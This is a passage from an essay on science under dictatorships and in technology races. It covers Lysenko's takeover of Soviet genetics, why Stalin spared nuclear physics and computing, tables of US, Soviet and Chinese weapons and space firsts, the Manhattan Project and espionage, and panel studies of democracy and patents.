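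It also gave the Allies people with a strong reason to ask. Walker doubts that the United States would have spent so much on a bomb without credible reports of a German project, which fits Taylor's theory that countries innovate when they feel threatened. Germany's leaders did not feel threatened in 1940, having just defeated France. According to Heisenberg's own account, reported by Time, they expected the war to end early and forbade large projects that would not bring quick results.

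If the Nazis had kept all their physicists, Germany might have understood by mid-1940 how a bomb would work. It would still have had to choose the plutonium route at once, build reactors under Allied bombing and finish in about four years. Britain had Frisch and Peierls, their memorandum and much more academic freedom than Germany, but it did not build its own bomb until after the war. The purge of physicists probably deprived Germany of a small chance of a bomb, and it helped the Allies get theirs sooner. The larger reasons for the German failure were the army's preference for quick results and the size of the industrial effort required.

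## Lysenko, Soviet genetics and the sparing of Soviet physics

Lenard and Stark never persuaded the Nazi leadership to make their physics official, but Trofim Lysenko had much more success with Stalin. In 1948 the Soviet Union banned genetics and began teaching Lysenko's biology instead, and did not fully lift the ban until the mid-1960s. Soviet physicists faced similar ideological attacks in the same years, but they kept relativity and quantum mechanics and built nuclear weapons. Geneticists and physicists worked for the same state under the same official philosophy, so comparing them helps show when a dictatorship wrecks its own science and when it holds back.

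### Soviet genetics before Lysenko

Soviet genetics was among the best in the world in the 1920s. Its leading figure, the plant scientist Nikolai Vavilov, travelled to about 50 countries to collect seeds of crops and their wild relatives for breeding. When the English geneticist William Bateson visited in 1925, Vavilov was running 400 research stations with around 20,000 workers, according to *Human genetics in troubled times and places*. *Lysenkoism Against Genetics* (Borinskaya, Ermolaev and Kolchinsky, 2019) describes a lively exchange with the West. The American geneticists Hermann Muller and Calvin Bridges worked in the Soviet Union, while Soviet geneticists worked in the United States and Germany. In 1930 Vavilov wrote to a colleague in America that research conditions were "continuously improving".

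A one-party state paid for all this because it expected genetics to improve its harvests. Like Imperial Germany, the Soviet Union built strong science without an elected government. But the geneticists depended on the government's goodwill, which they soon lost.

### Vernalization and heredity

Farmers sow winter wheat in autumn because it needs a spell of cold before it will flower, but in much of the Soviet Union, hard frosts could kill it. Lysenko, a young agronomist from a Ukrainian peasant family, proposed chilling the seeds first and sowing them in spring. He called this vernalization. Researchers in the United States, Russia and Germany already knew that chilling made plants develop faster, but they had not found that it raised yields. Vavilov thought it could be useful in the laboratory for crossing plants that normally flower at different times.

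Lysenko also claimed that vernalization would greatly increase harvests and change a plant's heredity, so that its descendants would inherit the effect. Geneticists already knew that the claim about heredity was false. They held that mutations arise without regard to what a plant needs, and that breeders improve crops by selecting the useful ones.

From 1932 Isaak Prezent, a Marxist philosopher, helped Lysenko turn these claims into a general doctrine. They called it "Michurinist biology" after Ivan Michurin, a popular fruit breeder whose main ideas were quite different. They denied that genes exist and claimed that a new environment could "retrain" plants. Lysenko also rejected statistics, which scientists needed to tell whether a treated field had really done better than an untreated one.

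### The takeover

In November 1929 four experts called vernalization promising but advised thorough testing before farmers used it widely. But in 1931 the government ordered its immediate use. Stalin was forcing peasants onto collective farms, agriculture was in crisis, and officials wanted quick results. Geneticists promised new crop varieties in four or five years, but Lysenko said he could produce them in two or three.

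Lysenko was only the head of a laboratory in Odessa during the famine of 1932–33, which killed about 6 million people and which some people blame on him. He did not take over the national agricultural academy until 1938. Borinskaya and colleagues attribute the deaths to collectivisation, the state's seizure of grain, drought and crop failures. Historians disagree about how bad the 1932 harvest was and what the government intended. Penner (1998) describes one school that thinks there was enough grain to keep people alive until the next harvest and that the state organised or exploited the famine. Lysenko did benefit from the famine. Afterwards the agriculture minister told Vavilov to give Lysenko every assistance, and Vavilov did.

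By 1935 vernalization had proved laborious, and it sometimes reduced the number of seeds that germinated. Lysenko blamed enemies, an explanation that appealed to Stalin, who had begun his terror. Vavilov lost the presidency of the agricultural academy that year. In April 1937 Lysenko complained that the academy's leaders were not supporting his work, and soon afterwards the authorities shot the new president and two deputies. Between 1936 and 1938 they shot 12 of the academy's 52 members on false charges.

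Lysenko became president in 1938. The next year he and Prezent complained to the prime minister, Vyacheslav Molotov, that Vavilov was giving the impression that the Soviet Union persecuted science. The police arrested Vavilov in 1940, and he starved to death in prison in early 1943. At his plant institute, at least 10 other leading researchers were shot or died in prison, 12 spent years in prison or exile, and more than 26 lost their jobs. Borinskaya and colleagues point out that this one institute lost more people than all of German biology did under the Nazis, who murdered two biologists and dismissed 39.

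Genetics survived the 1930s. Schools and universities still taught it, and after the war its supporters fought back. In April 1948 even Yuri Zhdanov, the Party official who supervised science, criticised Lysenko in public. Kojevnikov (1996), in *President of Stalin's Academy*, thinks Lysenko was close to losing until he appealed to Stalin. Borinskaya and colleagues think he was bound to win, and Stalin's letters support them. Stalin had already written to Lysenko in October 1947 that "the future belongs to Michurin". Zhdanov and the geneticists apparently did not know how strongly Stalin felt.

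Stalin had also given Lysenko 200 grams of seed from a wheat with branching ears. Lysenko promised that the wheat would yield 15,000 kilograms a hectare, about 20 times the normal Soviet harvest. This was very attractive after another famine had killed about 2 million people.

The agricultural academy met in Moscow from 31 July to 7 August 1948, with about 700 people present. Stalin had personally edited Lysenko's opening speech. Only 8 of the 56 speakers defended genetics. At the end Lysenko announced that the Party's Central Committee had approved his speech, so nobody could safely criticise it. Three of the eight immediately recanted. The geneticist Joseph Rapoport, the only one of the eight who never recanted, lost his Party membership and could not return to science for about ten years.

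### Khrushchev and the end of the ban

Towards the end of his life, Stalin seems to have been losing patience with Lysenko. In 1952 he let a botanical journal criticise Lysenko's ideas about species. But he died in March 1953, and Lysenko won over Stalin's successor, Nikita Khrushchev, with new promises of bigger harvests.

More than 300 scientists, including leaders of the nuclear and space programmes, signed a letter against Lysenko in 1955. Lysenko lost the presidency of the academy but stayed on as Khrushchev's adviser. Geneticists found new places to work in 1956 and 1957, when several physics institutes set up genetics laboratories and a new genetics institute opened in Novosibirsk.

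Lysenko lost his protection when the Central Committee removed Khrushchev in October 1964. Historians usually end the story in 1965, but *Lysenko unemployed* (Gordin, 2018) argues against this "rise and fall" account. Discrediting Lysenko's theory did not remove the institutions built on it. Pavel Lobanov, who had chaired the 1948 meeting, led the agricultural academy from 1965 to 1978, and Lysenko's followers continued to train students.

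The Soviet ban on genetics lasted about 16 years and the American immigration quotas 44, so the ban does not show that closed states always take longer to correct their mistakes. But Soviet critics had been right about Lysenko since the 1930s, and some died for saying so. Their 1955 letter had an effect only because Khrushchev had relaxed censorship, and Lysenko kept much of his influence until Khrushchev fell from power.

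### The damage

The dismissals are the best-documented part of the damage. Vladimir Strunnikov, who led an official commission on the history of Soviet genetics, counted 127 university teachers, including 66 professors, who lost their jobs in autumn 1948 alone. He put the total dismissed, demoted or removed from leadership at several thousand. At least three biologists killed themselves. Officials also destroyed textbooks, as well as mutant strains that geneticists needed for experiments and that would have taken years to replace.

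The ban also interrupted training. Lectures on genetics resumed at Leningrad University in 1955, and the first new genetics textbook came out only in 1963. A student who started a degree in 1948 could easily have finished it without learning any genetics. Biologists abroad worked out the structure of DNA during these years.

No one seems to have estimated how many scientific papers the Soviet Union lost to the ban on genetics, and an estimate would be hard to make. Waldinger could compare German departments that lost scientists with those that did not, but the Soviet ban hit every genetics department at once. Other branches of Soviet biology are a poor comparison group because the campaign soon spread to physiology, cell biology and microbiology.

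There is no good estimate of the lost harvests either, so the harm Lysenko did to Soviet farming is much less certain than the great harm he clearly did to Soviet genetics. War, weather and collective farming all affected yields, and some breeders quietly ignored the ban. Pavel Luk'ianenko, a former student of Vavilov's, used genetic methods to breed a high-yielding wheat that resisted rust, a fungal disease, but told the 1948 meeting that he owed it to Michurinist biology. deJong-Lambert and Krementsov (2017), in *The Lysenko Controversy as a Global Phenomenon, Volume 1*, take his career as evidence that the ban was less complete than historians used to think.

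### Ideology, patronage and the Cold War

The simplest explanation for Lysenko's success is ideology. Valery Soyfer, a Soviet-born biologist who wrote a history of the affair, emphasises the Party's determination to control science. Stalin himself believed that organisms inherit acquired traits, and the idea that plants could be remade suited a government that hoped to do the same with people.

But Marxism did not require anyone to reject genes. Muller was a committed communist and one of Lysenko's fiercest opponents. East Germany had the same official ideology as the Soviet Union, and hardly any of its biologists took up Lysenko's ideas. In 1950 Stalin intervened in linguistics to replace a home-grown revolutionary doctrine with the traditional theory that scholars used abroad. Lysenko drew useful accusations from Marxist ideology, but other scientists used the same language to defend very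 different theories.

The historian David Joravsky put more weight on the farm crisis and on officials who wanted practical results. The early history supports his view. According to one chapter in deJong-Lambert and Krementsov's book, Ukrainian agriculture officials promoted Lysenko for reasons of their own, and newspapers mostly repeated what the officials told them. Another chapter compares Lysenko with the Demchinskys, who had earlier offered Russia a similar miracle method for growing cereals without success, to show how much scientists helped Lysenko's career. Vavilov, for example, praised Lysenko's experiments at an international congress in 1932.

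Patronage could do so much damage because the state paid for all research. The chemist Arnold Weissberger could go to Kodak when British universities turned him down, but Soviet geneticists had no private employers to go to. Even so, separate institutions within the state gave some protection. The Academy of Sciences lost fewer biologists in 1948 than the universities did, and the physics institutes later sheltered geneticists. This is good evidence that having several funders matters, even when none is independent of the government.

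The historian Nikolai Krementsov emphasises the Cold War in explaining the 1948 ban on genetics. Lysenko had been powerful for a decade by then, but Stalin imposed the ban only after the wartime alliance had collapsed and ties to Western colleagues had become suspicious. This explains the timing of the ban well, but it cannot explain Lysenko's rise or Vavilov's arrest, which came earlier. Patronage seems to explain Lysenko's rise best, while the Cold War and Stalin's own beliefs together seem to best explain the ban.

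The historian Loren Graham asked why the rest of Soviet science did so well. His provocative answer, as Gerovitch (2001) summarises it in *'Mathematical Machines' of the Cold War*, is that money seems to have mattered more than freedom. That fits physics, which had plenty of money, but not genetics, which also had generous funding until the government turned against it.

### The physics conference of 1949

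After Lysenko's victory, some physicists tried to do the same in their own field. Those at Moscow University resented the Academy of Sciences, whose physicists controlled the journals and the best posts. Like Stark in Germany, they had professional reasons for an ideological attack. They accused leading Academy physicists, many of them Jewish, of "idealism" (doubting the reality of the physical world) and "cosmopolitanism" (excessive admiration for the West).

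The Ministry of Higher Education and the Academy planned a national conference for 21–26 March 1949, with 600 participants. According to Kojevnikov's account, which draws on archival records, the organising committee held 41 long sessions, rehearsed the speeches and told several physicists to criticise themselves. Its draft resolution condemned Lev Landau, Abram Joffe and Pyotr Kapitsa, three of the country's most eminent physicists, but would not have banned relativity or quantum mechanics. Kojevnikov thinks the resolution would mainly have changed who held power in Soviet physics.

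The conference never took place. In the popular explanation, the secret police chief, Lavrenty Beria, who ran the atomic project, asked its scientific director, Igor Kurchatov, whether the country should get rid of relativity and quantum mechanics. Kurchatov replied that the bomb depended on them, and Beria told Stalin, who cancelled the meeting. Stalin supposedly replied, "Leave them in peace. We can always shoot them later," according to a review of David Holloway's book *Stalin and the Bomb*.

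The evidence for this conversation is poor. In one version, quoted in an online post by the physicist Ludwik Kowalski, the nuclear physicist E. Kruglyakov says he heard the story from Kurchatov's deputy, Igor Golovin. Kojevnikov found no document to support it. He adds that Kurchatov had little influence because he had not yet tested a bomb, and that nobody could safely say that correct philosophy might harm physics. According to the records, the Party's Secretariat postponed the meeting on 9 April, after an official wrote that the organisers had not prepared it properly and gave no new date. Kojevnikov suspects a quiet intrigue involving the Academy's president, the physicist Sergei Vavilov, who was Nikolai Vavilov's brother.

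Pechenkin (2025), in *Ideological pressure on science in the Soviet Union*, also says that no document explains the cancellation. The story could still be true, since a private conversation about a secret weapon might well have left no record, but it is weak evidence.

There is better evidence that the bomb protected physicists more generally. Kojevnikov notes that even during the months of accusations, the organising committee left alone anyone who worked on the bomb. Stalin had made it a top priority after Hiroshima, and the first Soviet test took place in August 1949. Anyone who attacked the people building it would have been taking a personal risk.

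Physicists outside the project were less safe. Joffe lost the directorship of his institute in 1950, during the anti-Jewish campaign. Physics had suffered earlier too. In 1931 the police arrested the senior physicist Pyotr Lazarev for supposed sabotage, and the authorities closed his institute.

### Computers without cybernetics

Cybernetics is the study of control and communication in machines and living things. American writers influenced by it described computers as "giant brains", and in May 1950 a Soviet journalist mocked their enthusiasm (Gerovitch 2015, *How the Computer Got Its Revenge on the Soviet Union*). Soviet critics later condemned cybernetics as a reactionary pseudoscience.

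The government was building computers at the same time. In September 1950 the director of the main computer institute, Mikhail Lavrent'ev, told his staff that they were 10 to 15 years behind the Americans and had to catch up in five. The military needed the machines for nuclear weapons, missiles and missile defence. Engineers therefore presented computers as mere calculating devices with no connection to cybernetics.

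This kept the work going but restricted it. Gerovitch's study of early Soviet computing finds that specialists limited themselves largely to mathematical physics and gave up on modelling biological or social systems. Military demand and secrecy also left little computing power for civilian use.

After Stalin's death, the mathematicians Sergei Sobolev and Aleksei Lyapunov and the computer pioneer Anatoly Kitov published the first favourable account of cybernetics in the Soviet scientific press. Flores (2022) introduces this account in *Soviet Cybernetics*. Sobolev had worked on the atomic bomb, and *Sobolev of the Euler School* (2008) praises him for defending both cybernetics and genetics. By the early 1960s cybernetics had become "science in the service of communism", according to the publisher's summary of Gerovitch's *From Newspeak to Cyberspeak*. The condemnation of cybernetics lasted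 only a few years, but they were important years for computing.

### What Stalin spared

Stalin tended to spare research whose failure would show quickly and matter to him. Cosmology, by contrast, had no military use. Party philosophers taught that the universe was infinite and eternal, and objected to the big bang theory because it sounded like divine creation. The Party did not purge cosmologists, but Kragh (2012), in *The Universe, the Cold War, and Dialectical Materialism*, reports that Soviet scientists published no models of the universe as a whole like those discussed in the West between 1934 and 1958. They avoided the subject because it was dangerous and the state did not need it.

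| Field | Importance to Stalin | How failure would show | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Genetics and plant breeding | High, because of food shortages | Slowly, and mixed up with weather and farm policy | Ban from 1948 |
| Nuclear physics | High | A bomb would fail to explode | Attacks, but no ban |
| Computing | High for weapons | Machines would fail or give wrong answers | Rapid building, with limits on use |
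| Cosmology | Low | No practical test | Research nearly stopped |

The case of genetics shows that a field's importance to the state was not enough to protect its scientists. Stalin cared a great deal about harvests, and vernalization had failed by 1935. But a bad harvest could have many causes, and Lysenko could blame saboteurs, report imaginary successes and promise something new for the next season. Tests protect scientists best when the results come quickly, are hard to fake and make it clear who is at fault.

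This pattern comes from a handful of cases, and linguistics doesn't fit it, since Stalin restored the traditional theory there although it had no practical test. Luck and personal connections clearly mattered too. Still, the pattern explains why genetics and physics were treated differently better than ideology does, because both fields faced much the same accusations.

If it holds more widely, a closed state is less likely to ruin its work on missiles, aircraft engines or computers than on subjects whose results take decades to judge. Lysenko's case is therefore a poor guide to how a dictatorship will treat technologies with clear tests of performance. Cases like his lower the average quality of science in closed states but need not slow a programme that the ruler is watching.

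But the protection covers only the work that a test measures, and Soviet computing suffered in the areas that the military did not need. It may also come too late, since the police can arrest a young scientist years before anyone knows that the subject matters. Clear tests do less to protect basic research because, as Polanyi argued, nobody can foresee its uses.

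## How long leads lasted in twentieth-century weapons and space races

Weapons and spacecraft face clear tests. A bomb either explodes or fails, and anyone with a suitable radio could hear the first satellite. If clear tests protect scientists in a closed state, as the Soviet record suggests, such a state should compete best in these fields. These fields also supply most of the dated cases for testing whether liberal institutions confer a lasting scientific edge in strategic technology races.

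### Who was first, and by how much

The first table includes a contest between the United States and the Soviet Union only if both governments paid for programmes with the same goal and a single event marks success. That event is the first successful test or flight, except for multiple-warhead missiles, where it is entry into service. Lead times are rounded to the nearest month.

| Achievement | United States | Soviet Union | First | Lead time |
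|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fission bomb | 16 July 1945 | 29 August 1949 | United States | 4 years 1 month |
| Two-stage hydrogen bomb | 1 November 1952 | 22 November 1955 | United States | 3 years 1 month |
| Intercontinental missile, full-range flight | 28 November 1958 | 21 August 1957 | Soviet Union | 1 year 3 months |
| Satellite | 31 January 1958 | 4 October 1957 | Soviet Union | 4 months |
| Human in orbit | 20 February 1962 | 12 April 1961 | Soviet Union | 10 months |
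| People on the Moon | 20 July 1969 | Never | United States | Never closed |
| Land-based missiles with several separately aimed warheads | 19 August 1970 | 1974 or 1975 | United States | 4 to 5 years |

The last Soviet date is uncertain because *The Origin of MIRV* gives 1975 and *The window of vulnerability that wasn't* (Podvig, 2008) gives 1974.

China was a much poorer latecomer with no chance of being first, so its dates need a separate table.

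| Achievement | China | First country | China's delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fission bomb | 16 October 1964 | United States, 1945 | 19 years 3 months |
| Hydrogen bomb | 17 June 1967 | United States, 1952 | 14 years 8 months |
| Satellite | 24 April 1970 | Soviet Union, 1957 | 12 years 7 months |
| Intercontinental missile, full-range flight | 18 May 1980 | Soviet Union, 1957 | 22 years 9 months |

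The United States beat the Soviet Union four to three, but small changes to the counting rule change the score. Ord (2022), in *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb*, dates the intercontinental missile to 1959 for the United States and 1960 for the Soviet Union, apparently because he counts entry into service. Under that rule, the United States wins five to two. All three Soviet wins in the original count came from one rocket, the R-7, so counting them as a single success could make the score four to one. Adding every first in space, such as the first probe to hit the Moon, the first woman in orbit and the first spacewalk, would put the Soviet Union ahead.

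Which country won the race to the hydrogen bomb depends on what counts as one. The American device of 1952 weighed some 80 tons, and no aircraft could have carried it. In August 1953 the Soviet Union tested the Sloika, or "layer cake", a bomb about the size of the one dropped on Nagasaki and 20 times as powerful. About a fifth of its energy came from fusion. American experts have usually said that it was not a true hydrogen bomb because, unlike the two-stage design, it could not be scaled up almost without limit. Wellerstein and Geist (2017), in *The secret of the Soviet hydrogen bomb*, think this verdict reflects politics as well as physics. The Soviet Union was first if the goal was a fusion weapon that a bomber could carry.

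I would put little weight on a score that moves this easily.

 

American leads over the Soviet Union lasted at least three years, while the United States closed every Soviet lead within 15 months. This supports the idea that open societies have an advantage, but the American economy was also roughly twice the size of the Soviet one, and a richer country can catch up faster whatever its institutions.

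The record of the countries that followed the leaders is less favourable to open societies. The Soviet Union tested a fission bomb three years before Britain, although British scientists had worked on the American one. France tested its first bomb in February 1960, more than four years before China, but China tested a hydrogen bomb 14 months before France did. China took two years and eight months to get from its first fission test to its first hydrogen bomb test, while the United States took more than seven years. China's hydrogen bomb test came during the Cultural Revolution, when its universities had stopped teaching. The state shielded the weapons programme from the chaos, but imperfectly. In 1968 a mob beat to death Yao Tongbin, a leading specialist in missile materials.

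Even a long lead could be hard to use. The United States had only about nine atomic bombs in mid-1946 and about 170 in 1949, and its monopoly did not stop Stalin from blockading West Berlin in 1948. The American lead in missiles with multiple warheads was not decisive either. According to *Diverting the Arms Race into the Permitted Channels*, President Nixon and his adviser Henry Kissinger misjudged how fast the Soviet programme was moving. Podvig reports that once the Soviet Union had the technology, it added about 500 warheads a year to its land-based missiles and overtook the United States in that category.

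### The Manhattan Project

The atomic bomb is the most famous case of an open society winning a technology race, but the United States built it with a secret, centralised state programme. The United States was also slow to start. Ord counts three years of minor government commitment, costing $15 million in total. During that time American scientists overlooked the need for fast neutrons, without which a uranium bomb would fizzle.

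In July 1941 Britain's MAUD Committee reported that a bomb was feasible. Lyman Briggs, who ran the American uranium committee, filed the report away without showing it to his scientists. Mark Oliphant, an Australian physicist in the British programme, flew to the United States to find out why nobody had replied. He told the physicist Ernest Lawrence about the results, and the two men pressed the case for a bomb in Washington. In the three years from September 1942, under General Leslie Groves, the American programme spent over 100 times as much as it had in the previous three, but the whole effort cost only as much as nine days of American war spending.

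Critics who could bypass a bad official clearly helped, but the Soviet Union had them too. The young physicist Georgii Flerov noticed that British and American papers on fission had stopped appearing, and in April 1942 he wrote directly to Stalin to warn him.

The project suspended much of what Merton and Polanyi valued. Its scientists worked on assigned problems and could not publish. Vannevar Bush, who oversaw wartime research, told them not to discuss policy. In July 1945 the Hungarian physicist Leo Szilard and 69 colleagues petitioned President Truman not to use the bomb until Japan had seen the full surrender terms and had a chance to accept them. The petition never reached him, and Groves fired many of the signers.

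Admitting foreign scientists was the liberal policy that mattered most. Research was a small part of the bomb's cost, but no government could have hired many more first-rate physicists during the war. The plutonium bomb depended on implosion, which uses shaped explosives to squeeze a ball of metal evenly from all sides. Ord thinks it would probably have come too late without John von Neumann, Edward Teller and George Kistiakowsky. Von Neumann and Teller came from Hungary, and Kistiakowsky came from what is now Ukraine.

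The Department of Energy's *The Manhattan Project* (2010) calls the project the organisational model for later American "big science". The American Moon programme followed that model and was more centralised than the Soviet one. Soviet leaders approved a landing only in 1964, three years after President Kennedy did, and divided the money among rival designers. Their Moon rocket failed on all four of its test flights.

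### Why the Soviet Union caught up

The first American bomb showed that a bomb could work, which was the most valuable secret. As Ord explains, a government that starts such a programme risks spending a fortune and getting nothing. Suppose a bomb would be worth 100 to a government and cost 40. If the government sees a 20 percent chance of success, the expected benefit is 20, which is less than the cost, so the programme is not worth starting. Once a rival has exploded a bomb, success is almost certain and the expected benefit rises to nearly 100. Stalin expanded his project immediately after Hiroshima.

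Spies then told Soviet scientists which methods worked. Klaus Fuchs, a communist who had fled Nazi Germany, joined the British programme in 1941 and went on to Los Alamos, the laboratory in New Mexico that designed the bomb. Theodore Hall, a young American physicist there, offered to help the Soviet Union in November 1944. Until 1943 Soviet scientists thought a reactor needed enriched uranium, which they could not make. They learned from espionage that ordinary uranium would do and that the reactor would produce plutonium for a bomb. In October 1945 Fuchs supplied a detailed description of the implosion design.

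The first Soviet bomb was almost identical to the first American one. According to OSTI's *Espionage and the Manhattan Project*, spying probably sped up the Soviet bomb by at least 12 to 18 months, and Ord reports a common estimate of one to two years. On these estimates, the American lead would have been five or six years without spying. Openness contributed to the leak, because Britain's willingness to employ refugees brought it the spy Fuchs as well as Frisch and Peierls. Most of the spies acted from conviction, and Moscow could recruit them partly because communists could organise freely in Britain and the United States.

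The Americans also published a good deal themselves. In August 1945 the government released the Smyth Report, an official account meant to establish what scientists could and could not discuss. The first version mentioned by mistake that some fission products can stop a reactor's chain reaction. The second version omitted that sentence, and Soviet readers who compared the two line by line learned that the problem was important.

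Espionage explains much less about how the Soviet Union got the hydrogen bomb. Teller argued that Fuchs had passed on valuable ideas, but the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2025) reports that Hans Bethe, who had led the theorists at Los Alamos, disagreed. Fuchs last had contact with the American work in 1946, five years before Teller and Stanislaw Ulam found the design that succeeded. Wellerstein and Geist suggest that Soviet scientists reached a similar design largely through their work on the Sloika, an earlier layered bomb. If so, the Soviet Union could stay within about three years of the United States by its own efforts.

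Captured materials and people helped too. Igor Kurchatov, who headed the Soviet project, estimated that uranium found in Germany brought forward his first plutonium reactor by about a year. This overlaps with the time saved by spying, so adding the two would overstate the total. The Soviet Union also brought in more than 2,000 German specialists in 1946, while the United States took Wernher von Braun and over a hundred of his rocket engineers. China had Soviet advisers and Western-trained scientists such as Qian Xuesen.

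### The V-2, nerve agents and Sputnik

Dictatorships also achieved important firsts. Germany's V-2, the first long-range ballistic missile, made its first successful flight in October 1942. The Soviet Union flew a copy six years later. But the V-2 carried only about a ton of explosive and often missed its target by miles, so the lead did little to help Germany.

Germany held a lead of more than eight years in nerve agents. Gerhard Schrader, a chemist at IG Farben, discovered the first one, tabun, in December 1936 while looking for insecticides. Germany made about 12,000 tons of it, and the Allies learned of tabun only in April 1945. Hitler never used it against them, partly because advisers thought the Allies probably had something similar. Schrader's discovery counts against the view that closed states can only pursue known goals, since nobody had told him to find a weapon, although the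 company he worked for predated the dictatorship.

Neither case meets the rule for the first table, because the Allies were not trying to build the same thing. Loosening the rule to include them would also mean including Allied firsts, such as the proximity fuse, which explodes a shell near its target.

The Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first satellite, on the R-7, a missile built large enough to carry a heavy early hydrogen warhead. The R-7 could therefore lift much more into orbit than American rockets could. Sputnik weighed 84 kilograms and the first American satellite 14. The chief designer, Sergei Korolev, had been imprisoned in Stalin's terror from 1938 to 1944, partly in a Siberian labour camp, and had nearly died. His career supports the claim that persecution harms science, but counts against the claim that liberal states win technology races.

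### Computers and microelectronics

The Soviet Union did far worse in computing. It built some good machines of its own, but by 1967 American models were so far ahead that Soviet leaders decided to import and imitate them, according to Cappiello. The result was Ryad, a family of computers modelled on IBM's System/360. Time reported that KGB agents had apparently taken one of the IBM machines from West Germany.

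Copying the IBM machine was a reasonable choice because it promised to save time and money and gave Soviet users access to a huge stock of existing programs. The Russian Virtual Computer Museum cites Soviet research showing that programs for the IBM machine used one-third to two-thirds of the memory that similar Soviet programs needed.

IBM delivered its first System/360 in 1965. The first Soviet-bloc Ryad machines reached production only around 1972, when IBM was already selling its next series. In the 1970s the CIA's *Soviet RYAD Computer Program* judged the project at least three years behind schedule. *The Soviet Bloc's United System of Computers* (1978) considered Ryad important but backward by Western and Japanese standards.

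A lag of seven or eight years matters much more in computing than in atomic weapons. An atomic bomb is just as destructive if it arrives four years late. If computers double in performance every two years, a country that is eight years behind has machines one-sixteenth as powerful, and even a perfect copy is out of date when it leaves the factory. The lag also makes it harder to catch up, because engineers need good computers to design better ones. The CIA (1985) attributed Soviet weakness in computer-aided design partly to a shortage of good computers.

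A targeted state programme works well when leaders can name the goal, one organisation can gather the people needed, and a few working examples are enough. But computing needed thousands of improvements in chips, disks, software and factory methods, and customers discovered many of the uses. The United States had more than 100 computer makers by Time magazine's count, so a bad decision by one did not hold back the rest. Soviet factories already had guaranteed sales under the plan, so they had little to gain from a risky new product.

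Political control also did some damage. The CIA reported that Soviet officials worried that opponents of the regime might use computers, much as Acemoglu and Robinson's theory would predict. But Soviet institutions do not explain the whole gap, because Western export controls also kept the country from buying the best equipment. Nor did a country need elections to succeed in chips. Samsung, a privately owned South Korean company with access to foreign technology and customers, began making advanced memory chips in 1983 under a military government.

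### Kornai on capitalism and Graham on funding

In *Innovation and Dynamism*, the Hungarian economist János Kornai sees the same pattern across the whole economy. He credits capitalism with every revolutionary new product for civilian use and says socialism produced, at most, new military products. He attributes this difference to capitalism's strong incentives for enterprise.

The list depends on what counts as a revolutionary product. The Soviet Union opened the first nuclear power station to supply a public grid, in 1954, and was making synthetic rubber on a large scale by 1932. But a few additions would not change the overall result, and the smaller size of the socialist world does not explain it. If socialist countries did a fifth of the world's research and were as good at it as everyone else, the chance that 50 independent breakthroughs would all come from elsewhere would be 0.8⁵⁰,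 or about 1 in 70,000.

Kornai compares economic systems, and the winning side of his count includes capitalist dictatorships, so his result is little evidence about political freedom. China has since combined markets with party rule and a large public sector, an arrangement that Kornai considered unstable. Batson (2018), in *Why was Kornai wrong about the sustainability of China’s market socialism?*, finds his diagnosis of the system's internal conflicts brilliant, but the system has lasted. Kornai's evidence is therefore much stronger for the benefits of secure property and many independent funders than for those of elections or academic freedom.

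Loren Graham bases his view that money mattered more than freedom in Soviet science on how heavily the state funded it. MIT Technology Review's *Peering in at Soviet Science* quotes him as saying that the Soviet Union repressed science "atrociously" but funded it more generously for its means than any other country ever had. The 1990s seem to support his view. Russian scientists gained freedom but lost most of their money, and Graham (2002), in *Russian Basic Science After Ten Years of Transition and Foreign Support*, describes widespread fears that Russian science would die.

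That decade is a poor test, though, because the economy collapsed and the borders opened at the same time, and many scientists left. Graham's argument also concerns how much science a country produces, whereas Merton asked how much of its potential it uses. By the end, the Soviet Union had the largest scientific community in the world, but only eight of its citizens had won Nobel prizes in the sciences. That count understates Soviet achievement, since some prizes for Soviet work came later and Soviet scientists were poorly connected to nominators, but even after a generous correction it is small for a community that size.

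Graham later stressed the limits of what money had achieved. His *Why Does Russia Have So Much Trouble Modernizing?* describes three centuries of attempts to transfer Western technology to Russia in the hope that it would take root. In an interview, he said that Russian leaders often mistake the problem for one of technology itself. His two positions are compatible, because generous funding gave the Soviet Union excellent physics and a place in every weapons race it entered but could not supply the investors, property rights and competing firms that turn good science into an industry.

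## Cross-country studies of democracy, academic freedom and patents

Case histories cover a few large countries, and the choice of cases can influence the result. Economists have also tested statistically whether the claim holds on average across many countries. Their results disagree, partly because the studies measure different kinds of freedom and partly because patents are a poor guide for comparing invention between countries.

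### Comparing a country with its own past

Free countries tend to have more patents than unfree ones, but they also tend to be richer and to have stronger universities. A panel study tries to get round this by following the same countries over many years and comparing each one with its own past. In this invented example, freedom runs from 0 to 1:

| | Freedom, 2000 | Patents, 2000 | Freedom, 2010 | Patents, 2010 |
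|---|---|---|---|---|
| Country A | 0.8 | 1,000 | 0.8 | 1,200 |
| Country B | 0.3 | 100 | 0.5 | 132 |

Suppose that in 2000 country A is freer than country B and has ten times as many patents. A panel study compares how the two countries change over time, not this initial gap, which any lasting difference between them could explain. If patents then grow by 20 percent in A, where freedom stays the same, and by 32 percent in B, where freedom rises by 0.2, the rise in freedom is associated with 10 percent more patents (1.32 ÷ 1.20 = 1.10). Economists call this method "fixed effects" because it removes whatever is fixed about each country. Most studies also remove changes that affect all countries in the same year.

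The method cannot separate the effect of freedom from that of other causes that change at the same time. A war, for instance, may bring both a crackdown on universities and a collapse in patenting. The method also discards some of the most important evidence, because it removes fixed differences between countries. If a century of freedom gave a country excellent universities, most of that benefit would be removed too. Panel studies are therefore better at showing what happens soon after freedom changes than what a country gains from being free for a long time.

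### Democracy and patents

Several studies test the "Popper hypothesis", named after Popper's argument that science needs free criticism. *Does democracy cause innovation?* (Gao, Zang and colleagues, 2017) found that becoming a democracy had no direct positive effect on innovation, and *Democracy's limited impact on innovation* (Ahmed, Khan and colleagues, 2024) found no significant link in developing countries. But *The impacts of democracy on innovation* (Wang, Feng and colleagues, 2021) and *Does Democracy Spur Technological Innovation?* (Seo and Lee, 2024) both found a positive effect. *Connecting the dots between democracy and innovation* (Yoon, Boudreaux and Kim, 2024) found a small benefit that came through press freedom.

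| Study | Countries and years | What it counts | Method | Effect of democracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues | 156, 1964–2010 | American patents, their citations and their originality | Difference-in-differences | None found |
| Wang and colleagues | 132, 1980–2017 | Patent and trademark applications | Panel method designed to deal with reverse causation | Positive |
| Ahmed and colleagues | 61 developing, 2013–2020 | Output score in the Global Innovation Index | Several, including fixed effects | None found |
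| Seo and Lee | 101, 1997–2018 | American patents | Model for count data, with and without fixed effects | Positive |
| Yoon and colleagues | 121, 2000–2010 | American patents | Fixed effects, split into separate channels | Small gain through press freedom |

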